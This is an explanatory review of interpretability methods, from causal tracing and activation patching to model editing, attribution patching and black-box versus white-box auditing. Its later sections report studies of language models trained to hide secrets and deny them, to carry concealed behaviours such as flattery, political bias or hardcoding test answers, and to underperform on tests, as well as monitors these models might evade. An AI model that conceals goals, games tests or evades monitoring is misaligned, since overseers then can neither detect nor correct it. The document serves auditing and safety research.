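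Causal tracing comes from mediation analysis, a method for studying how a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a language model's output.

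In one example from Vig and colleagues, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the activation it has for "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the neuron's activation for "nurse". Researchers can run the same sentence through a model under every condition, whereas a drug trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

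### Effects in the example network

On the clean input (1,1,1), the example network has hidden activations of (2,1,1) and an output of 1.5. The corrupted input (0,0,1) lowers the output to 0.5, so the total effect is 1.

| Restored | h1, h2, h3 | y | Indirect effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | | |
| h1 | 2, 0, 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 200% |
| h2 | 0, 1, 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −100% |
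| h3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| h1 and h2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 100% |

A recovery of 200% can't be a share of the output. Restoring h1 alone produces the activations (2,0,1), which no input to this network can produce, because h2 is always 1 when h1 is 2. In mediation analysis terms, changing the input has an indirect effect of 2 through h1 and a direct effect of −1, which passes through h2.

The single-unit recoveries add up to 100% here only because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. In deeper networks they often don't. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which u passes its value to v, and v passes it to the output. Restoring either one recovers the whole output, so adding their effects counts the same change twice.

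The negative score for h2 is also easy to misread. This unit corrects h1's double count, so it has nothing to correct when h1 is 0. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of effect in a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. Restoring single MLP layers in the middle of the network gave recoveries of −5% to −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between a clean component and its corrupted surroundings, not to those layers suppressing French.

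The choice of corruption determines what the result explains. With (1,1,0) as the corrupted input, the output falls from 1.5 to 1. Restoring h3 recovers 100% of the loss, and restoring h1 or h2 recovers none of it. With (0,1,1), x1, h1 and h2 all change but the output stays at 1.5, so the total effect is zero and there is no loss to trace. Restoring h1 would still raise the output to 2.5, but this isn't a recovery because the output never fell.

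### Recalling facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. The correct next token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a state had a large effect in two places. One was in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Space Needle".

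| Restored at the subject's last token | Average rise in the correct token's probability |
|---|---|
| Whole state after layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | 1.6 points |

Restoring one vector out of several hundred therefore recovers almost half of the total effect. The MLP and attention figures come from restoring the outputs of ten layers together, because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect.

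A further test supported the role of the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues restored a state as before, but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values so that they couldn't respond to the restored state. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring states in higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead didn't produce this pattern. This suggests that the middle MLP layers turn information about the subject into something that later layers can use to answer.

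The effect varies between facts in ways the averages don't show. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each fact, restoring the state at the last subject token raised the probability by 11 points, to 19.5%, so the effect doesn't peak at layer 15 for every fact. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the important token was "Windows", at the start of the name.

Meng and colleagues then proposed that the middle MLP layers store facts in their weights. Causal tracing alone can't establish this, because it changes activations, not weights.

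### Restoring and removing

Restoring a state in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the output back, given everything the corruption left intact. Removing a state means giving it its corrupted value during a clean run, which tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give opposite answers. This can be seen in the example network by treating x1 as the state and comparing two outputs, y and the hidden unit h2:

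| Output | Restoring x1 in (0,0,1) | Removing x1 from (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| y, for which either x1 or x2 is enough | Rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | Stays at 1.5 |
| h2, which needs both x1 and x2 | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |

x1 is sufficient but not necessary for y, and necessary but not sufficient for h2. Experiments that only restore states can miss components that work jointly, and those that only remove states can miss components that have duplicates.

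Removing a component can also fail to reveal its effect if the component has a backup. Suppose that a unit a copies the input x, a later unit computes b = ReLU(x − a), and the output is a + b. When x is 1, a is 1 and b is 0, so a supplies the whole output. If the experimenter sets a to 0, b rises to 1 and the output doesn't change. Restoring a to 1 in a run where x is 0 reveals its effect, because the output rises from 0 to 1. Holding b at 0 while removing a would also reveal it. Language models contain such backups. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which later components that were normally inactive became active after an earlier one was removed.

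Kulumba and colleagues used both tests on the model with the Latin trigger. Restoring the last MLP layer recovered 62% of the shift towards French, while no single attention head in the early layers recovered more than about 3%. Corrupting the state at the last token of the prompt at any layer completely stopped the switch to French, but it also damaged the model's other abilities. The model predicts the next word from that position, so nearly every behaviour depends on it, and this result provides little information about the trigger in particular.

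The same experiment shows that a probe can miss information the model uses. In many middle and later layers, linear probes for language classified the triggered text as English. Corrupting the last position in those layers still stopped the switch, so the signal was there in a form the probes couldn't detect.

### Choosing the corruption and the measure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the work on GPT-2 XL, corrupting prompts either with the noise that Meng and colleagues had used or by replacing the subject with a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". The peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

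Adding noise produces embeddings the model has never encountered, so later layers may behave abnormally. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the variation between token embeddings, because much weaker noise barely changed the predictions. Replacing the subject with another keeps the prompt normal, but it tests only the information that differs between the two subjects. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so a state that carries only that information is similar in both runs, and restoring it has little effect.

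Zhang and Nanda found clearer evidence of a problem with adding noise in a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads involved, including one in the first layer that helps by detecting the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", this head seemed to make the model worse at the task. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had stopped it from working normally. When they replaced the name instead, the head didn't appear harmful.

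When the measure was the difference between the two names' scores, tracing with either corruption detected only one of the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. A component that shows little effect in a trace may therefore still matter.

The measure of success can change the results as well. A probability can hardly fall when it is already close to zero, so it can hide components that oppose the correct answer. The difference between the scores of two answers (before softmax) doesn't have this limit. Suppose only "Paris" and "Rome" are possible, and the difference in favour of "Paris" is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run:

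| Restored component | Score difference | Recovery in score difference | Probability of "Paris" | Recovery in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0% | 0.25% | 0% |
| One that favours "Paris" by 3 | −3 | 25% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| One that opposes "Paris" by 3 | −9 | −25% | 0.01% | −0.2% |

The two components have equal and opposite effects on the scores, but the second component's effect almost disappears when measured as a probability. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement and score differences for these reasons. They don't conclude that results from noise are illusory, and replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks.

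### Restoring one direction in a layer

Some experiments overwrite only one direction in a layer's activations, leaving the rest as they were. The aim is to isolate a single piece of information, such as which of two names came first. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can produce the expected change in output even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network with one input and three hidden units:

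```
h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2·h2 + h3
```

The network returns its input, which only h3 carries to the output. The unit h1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while h2 could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the input is 1, and the experimenter restores information from a run in which the input was 5. Overwriting h3 gives an output of 5, as expected. Overwriting the direction halfway between h1 and h2 changes the activations (h1, h2, h3) from (1,0,1) to (3,2,1), and the output, 2·h2 + h3, is also 5. This second overwrite changes the output because h1 differs between the runs and h2 is connected to the output, a route that the network never uses on its own.

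Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared when they inserted activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. A loss above 100% means the model prefers the other name on average.

| Overwritten | Preference lost |
|---|---|
| All activations in the layer 8 MLP | −8% |
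| One direction in that MLP, chosen for its effect | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't reach the output | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream, chosen for its effect | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't reach the output | 127.5% |

Overwriting one direction in the MLP has a large effect, but overwriting the entire MLP has almost none, which is suspicious. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output shouldn't matter either, but it eliminates most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passes this second check.

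The word "illusion" is debatable. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the three-unit network the distinction depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the hidden units can put the misleading direction in the place of h3. They argue that this reasoning doesn't carry over to GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. An MLP may also really contain two directions with the same information and opposite effects, which cancel out until someone overwrites one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their results suggest that such directions exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate. In either case, the intervention shows what the direction can do when someone overwrites it, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary run.

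### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their storage hypothesis with a method for editing facts, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a lookup table, in which a vector k representing the subject retrieves a vector containing facts about it. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first finds a vector v that leads to this answer, then changes the weights:

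```
new W = W + (v − W·k) · uᵀ / (uᵀ·k),   where u = C⁻¹·k
```

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives v. The matrix C summarises the vectors that the layer normally receives, and using it limits the disturbance to other facts. Edits to a middle layer worked well, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that such layers store facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts that editing that layer will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger trace there (correlation of −0.13).

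ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. That can't be the whole reason tracing explained so little, because it also added little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task designed to resemble causal tracing.

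In the example network, an edit can work at a different unit from the one that tracing identifies. With (1,1,0) as the corrupted input, tracing identifies h3. Raising the weight of h3 from 0.5 to 1 makes the output at (1,1,1) equal to 2, but so does raising the weight of h1 from 1 to 1.25. The two edits differ only in their effects on other inputs. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit in another layer can override it. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME-style edit can work through a direction that the model doesn't normally use, which is a possible mechanism for such overrides.

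A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, and a strong trace is a poor guide to which layer to edit. A trace supports a claim only about particular prompts, a particular corruption and a particular state. In GPT-2 XL, for example, when noise hides the subject of these 1,000 prompts, restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token raises the correct answer's probability by 8.7 points on average. This result doesn't show that layer 15 contains 47% of the fact, or that the model has no other way to recall it.

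### Estimating the effects with gradients

A large model has too many heads and neurons to restore each one in a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass:

```
estimated effect = gradient at the corrupted activation · (clean activation − corrupted activation)
```

This estimate is exact for the example network's hidden units, because the output is a weighted sum of them. It can be far off when the output isn't linear in the restored state. Suppose the output is 1 − e^(−a), and a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Restoring a to 3 raises the output by 0.95, but the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × 3 = 3.

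In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured these errors in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each combination, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th in actual restoring experiments but 27th by attribution patching.

Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change, rather than from the curve of the restored neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang therefore add a correction based on the second derivative of the final output, which takes one more backward pass. In the example above, the correction is −4.5, which changes the estimate from 3 to −1.5 and makes it worse. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives 0.88, close to the true value. Real models show the same pattern:

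| Model and task | Gradient alone | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing between two names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 410M, choosing between two names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The corrections barely helped in Llama on factual recall, the setting in which causal tracing became known. Even with five steps, the average error was still about half the range of true effects. Estimates are therefore best for making a shortlist, which the experimenter then tests by restoring each state. Zhang and Wang also propose a score that flags unreliable estimates without this test. On Pythia 410M, the recommended threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the estimates it flagged were not off by that much. RelP, another alternative they cite, replaces the ordinary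 gradient with relevance propagation.

### Tracing what training changed

An internal state may matter only because it passes on what earlier layers computed. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by copying weights between two models instead of activations between two runs. The method copies one component's weights from a model further trained to follow instructions into its base model, keeping the input the same. Suppose the further training changed only the weights of u in a chain from u to v to the output. Copying v's activation would recover the new behaviour, but copying v's weights would have no effect, which shows that the change lies upstream of v.

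Sun and colleagues score a component by how much its weights restore an internal direction associated with following instructions. In their analysis, the weights that produce this direction are mostly in early layers, and attention heads in the middle layers gather and route the result. The method requires two models with the same architecture, and its scores depend on choosing the right direction.

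Asiaee also compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, but copied activations. In Pythia 410M, the five highest-ranked of 408 components recovered 34% of the improvement on maths problems, 93% on general-knowledge questions and 103% on biomedical questions. Improvement was measured by the probability of the reference answer, including the token that marks its end. That token accounted for 89% of the gain on general knowledge and at least 60% on biomedical questions, so these five components may mostly make the model stop after a short answer.

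Asiaee then tested whether the highest-ranked places were also good places to train. On the maths problems, small trainable additions did worse in the blocks chosen by tracing than in randomly chosen blocks, and did best when spread over the whole model. On the other two tasks, the traced blocks did slightly better, but by less than the variation between training runs. The test was imperfect because it chose blocks by their attention heads, although MLP layers were among the highest-ranked components. Still, the results agree with what Hase and colleagues found for editing.

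### Models that don't write from left to right

In GPT-2, the last token of a name is the first position with access to the whole name. The strong effect there might therefore result from the model processing text in one direction. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested this with masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Every position in these models has access to the whole text, including what comes later.

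The strongest early effect was again in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, though it was weaker and more spread out than in comparable left-to-right models. Of the two main models, LLaDA provides better evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on reading direction, because it was trained from scratch. Dream began as a copy of a left-to-right model and might have inherited the pattern.

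Editing worked best in a range of layers that partly overlapped the traced one. When the new answer was a single token, edits succeeded in both kinds of model. With longer answers, they failed much more often in the models that fill in blanks. Park and Jo had optimised each edit for a fully blank answer, but these models also process partly filled answers. Including those in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance without changing the edit's location.

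## Black-box and internal methods tested on the same task

Researchers can test whether internal access gives better answers by planting something in a model and comparing how often methods with different levels of access find it. Because they planted it, they know the right answer.

### Planted triggers in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained twelve faults into an image classifier. Each fault linked a trigger to a wrong label, as in these examples:

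| Type of trigger | Example | Wrong label | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style | The image redrawn in the texture of elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Natural object | A fork that was already in the photograph | Cicada | 30.8% |

They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch, so the methods only had to highlight it. Most struggled to do better than an edge detector, which knows nothing about the model. When the measure was the distance between the map and the patch's true outline, only occlusion, the image version of leave-one-out, consistently beat a blank map. (A blank map is harder to beat than it sounds. The patch covers about 8% of the image, so the blank map is right about the other 92%.)

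The second task was to find the trigger without any image that contained it. Attribution methods can't do this because they need an input to explain. Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that construct or assemble images, four of them versions of activation maximisation. For each method, 100 people looked at the resulting images and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no method helped people succeed more than half the time. None worked in general for the style triggers.

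Activation maximisation did better on the output unit for the wrong label than on the ten inner neurons that most increased that label's score. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together recognise a trigger, and that pictures of single neurons mostly show features unrelated to the trigger.

This benchmark includes no black-box method for comparison on the second task, so it can't show what internal access adds. It is also easier than real debugging, because planted triggers tend to have unusually strong effects and real investigators don't get eight options to choose from.

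### Secrets in language models

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two kinds of access in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained language models to use specific knowledge while denying that they had it. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt but wouldn't reveal what it said. A third tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it.

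A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, read one exchange and the output of one tool, then guessed the tested model's secret. The black-box tools changed the text that the tested model continued, for example by writing the first words of its reply (prefilling). The main white-box tools read activations. The logit lens converts a middle layer's vector into token scores as if the vector came from the last layer, and a sparse autoencoder lists the candidate features active in the vector.

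When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the models mostly refused. Making them continue a partly written reply or user message let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The white-box tools also helped in these two settings, but less. Almost no method worked on direct questions about the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using its secret, so the activations during a refusal often don't contain it. The comparison is therefore uneven, because the black-box tools obtained a new response to a better prompt, while the activation readers could use only the activations from the refusal. On ordinary questions, which the models needed their secrets to answer, the white-box tools helped in most settings. They gave little or no help on the same models before they were trained on their secrets,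 which shows that the useful signal came from that training.

The result also depended on the training data. In an earlier draft of the study, the secret-word and gender models were trained without any unrelated conversations. This distorted their activations and made the white-box tools unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues then mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples to prevent this.

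### Auditing 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested more tools on more behaviours. The researchers trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Each model then had one of two kinds of further training not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

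An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run, and it made ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's next message, or continuing plain text | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
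| Prefilling, with a second model writing many varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with the same help | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Pushing activations in an "honest" direction | White-box | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools did worse than the three best black-box ones. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had been trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The honesty tool did badly because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

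The three black-box techniques gave an advantage only when a second model wrote the prompts, adding 16 to 23 points. Much of the difference between tools may therefore come from how many good prompts each one uses. Three of the white-box tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so they were less likely to trigger a behaviour that appears only in particular situations.

Different tools helped with different behaviours. One group of models criticised AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the versions trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs when given a sparse autoencoder, 14 when given an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and 15 using prefilling with a second model. Another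 group gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the models had to write the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked there. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right guess. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder listed features for programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A tool can therefore fail in this benchmark because the agent misuses it. But no tool helped much with the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The best improvement over ordinary chat on these models was 2.1 points.

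### Behaviours that nobody planted

Models with planted behaviours may have unusual internals, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviours in ordinary models. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B said that a function returning a random whole number from 2 to 11 returned one from 2 to 9. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled it.

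The researchers used thousands of such experiments as questions with known answers. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if by at most 15. Opus answered either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to a tool that read the original model's activations.

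The predictions did not improve with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural-language autoencoders, which write a description of an activation vector. The result was the same for a second target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Another model tried overnight to optimise the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think the same kinds of tools worked in earlier audits because a planted secret shows up in the activations as something that appears nowhere in the conversation, so the auditor can look for what doesn't belong. The cause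 of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in this way.

This is strong evidence against these tools for this purpose, but it doesn't cover causal tracing. Karvonen and colleagues excluded all interventions because editing the prompt would have given the answer directly, and editing the activations would have come close. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can edit the prompt and count the responses, which is more reliable than any of the predictions. A full investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2. Internal tools would be most useful where no clean edit exists, such as in determining whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, but nobody can check the tools' answers in those cases.

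An activation reader can also fail because of its own training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that were trained further on the activations of models with a secret word. Some became unable to report that word. An auditor who gets no answer from such a tool can't tell whether the information is missing from the model or the tool has learned not to report it.

### Probes and monitors that read text

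Internal access has a clearer advantage for monitoring a model in use, because it can require far less computation. In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe uses a vector of 8,192 numbers that the model has already computed, so it adds only 8,192 multiplications per token. Monitoring the text with a separate 8-billion-parameter language model takes about 8 billion multiplications per token, roughly a million times as many.

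McKenzie and colleagues reported a saving of the same size in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). They trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise exchanges in which a mistake could do serious harm, then tested them on more realistic data. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text. Since the evidence for high stakes is in the conversation, this task doesn't test whether a probe can detect something the text doesn't show.

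A probe and a text monitor can also work in sequence. If the monitor checks only the requests flagged by the probe in the earlier example, it checks about 10,100 requests in a million, or about 1%. However, it never sees the one in a hundred harmful requests that the probe misses.

A text monitor can also watch a model that someone else runs, and a person can read the passage it flagged. Barez and colleagues point out that simple text filters take little time and computation but are easy to get around, while stronger ones take more. They expect internal monitors to catch deception that doesn't appear in the output, but the unsolved problems they list include false alarms on legitimate reasoning and models that learn to hide suspicious activity.

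### Ranking the internal methods

Someone with internal access still has to choose a method. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses four tasks and five language models to compare methods for locating mechanisms. Different methods did best in each of its two parts.

The first part of the benchmark tests how well methods identify the components, and the connections between them, that a model needs for a task. The best results came from gradient-based estimates related to attribution patching and from methods that learn which connections they can switch off. These results are compatible with the large errors that Zhang and Wang found in attribution patching, because the benchmark scores how well a selected set of components reproduces the model's behaviour. A method can select a good set without estimating each component's effect accurately.

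The second part tests how well methods can find where in a layer's activations the model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that overwriting the activations along it changes the output as changing the variable should. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. To use distributed alignment search, researchers have to specify which variable to look for. Makelov and colleagues also used it to find directions that changed the output as intended when overwritten, but that the model didn't normally use. A high score therefore shows that a method can control the output well, but doesn't establish how the model normally works.

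### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to weights, activations and gradients. This access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, study their causes, and retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability is merely suppressed. Casper and colleagues also ask for information about the training data and how the developer built and tested the system. Barez and colleagues take up the paper's point that a black-box test can show that a certain prompt defeats a safeguard, but not which part of the model failed or how to repair it. They also repeat its point that there is less incentive to learn how models work if audits rely only on such tests.

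Suppose a developer adds a unit h4 = ReLU(x1 − 5) to the example network and adds 10·h4 to its output. The new unit is zero on all eight normal inputs, so the outputs on those inputs can't reveal it. At (6,1,1), the output is 11.5 instead of 1.5. An auditor who reads the weights finds the unit immediately, but one who reads only activations or gradients on normal inputs doesn't, because h4 and its gradient are zero there. White-box access that excludes the weights may therefore not be enough. Even with all the weights, such a unit is not easy to find in a model that has billions of them.

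Contests between human auditors provide some evidence that wider access helps. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without the weights and the training data, so the contest can't show which of the two mattered. In another study, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

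In the results above, by contrast, the best black-box tools beat the internal ones on planted secrets and behaviours, and internal tools added nothing on natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

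These results show that giving auditors internal access won't automatically make audits more accurate. They cover only current tools, so they don't show that the information is missing from the model. Because the tested models had planted behaviours, the results also don't establish how hard it would be to audit a model that had learned to deceive in ordinary training. The case for access is stronger for evidence that outputs can't supply, such as which component caused a failure, than for finding the failure.

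Barez and colleagues consider internal analysis necessary for detecting intentions that don't show in outputs and for verifying that a model lacks an ability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that an ability is present. But they accept that current internal tools don't clearly help auditing agents, and they call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". For audits before release, they list behavioural tests, probes and automated auditing by language models as promising.

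Verifying that a mechanism is absent is hard in practice. According to the same survey, an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation gives no information about the other 70%. The survey recommends reporting exactly what an audit examined, for example that it found no mechanism for deception among the components with the highest 10% of attribution scores.

### What an outsider can run

Ordinary customers, like most outside auditors, get only black-box access. Commercial services return text, and some also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step. Some sell embeddings, which are vectors that represent a piece of text. These services don't provide gradients or the activations of the model that writes the answers.

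| Method | With text only | With probabilities of the likeliest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, LIME, SHAP | Yes, with many repeated responses | Yes, most easily for one-word answers |
| Saliency maps, relevance propagation | No | No |
| Activation maximisation | Only a search for prompts that often produce a chosen answer | The same search, using the answer's probability |
| Probing | No | No |
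| Causal tracing | No | No |

Even the first row presents a difficulty when a service returns probabilities only for text it has just written, because leave-one-out needs the probability of the original response after a deletion. The user can instead ask a question with a one-word answer, or count how often a behaviour occurs in repeated responses. With 30 responses to each version of a prompt, the difference between two frequencies has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so only large effects are clear. Deleting each sentence in turn from the 98-sentence text in the ContextCite example would take 2,970 responses.

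Embeddings can't replace a model's internal activations for probing because they usually come from a separate model made for searching and comparing texts. A probe trained on them gives information about that model rather than the one that answers questions.

Some black-box methods in the audits also require access that a customer may not have. Getting the model to continue plain text or write the user's next message requires control over how the service arranges the conversation, and prefilling requires permission to write the start of the reply. Cywiński and colleagues count some of these methods as non-standard. In AuditBench, an agent limited to ordinary chat succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 58% for the best black-box tool. The lower figure is closer to what a customer could expect.

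Asking a model to explain its behaviour needs no special access, but Rezaee and colleagues warn that such explanations can be plausible but wrong. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, then trained each to predict the other from the same data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

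An outsider who needs gradients or activations can use a model with public weights, as these studies did. All eight methods are then possible, but the results describe that model and not the commercial one.
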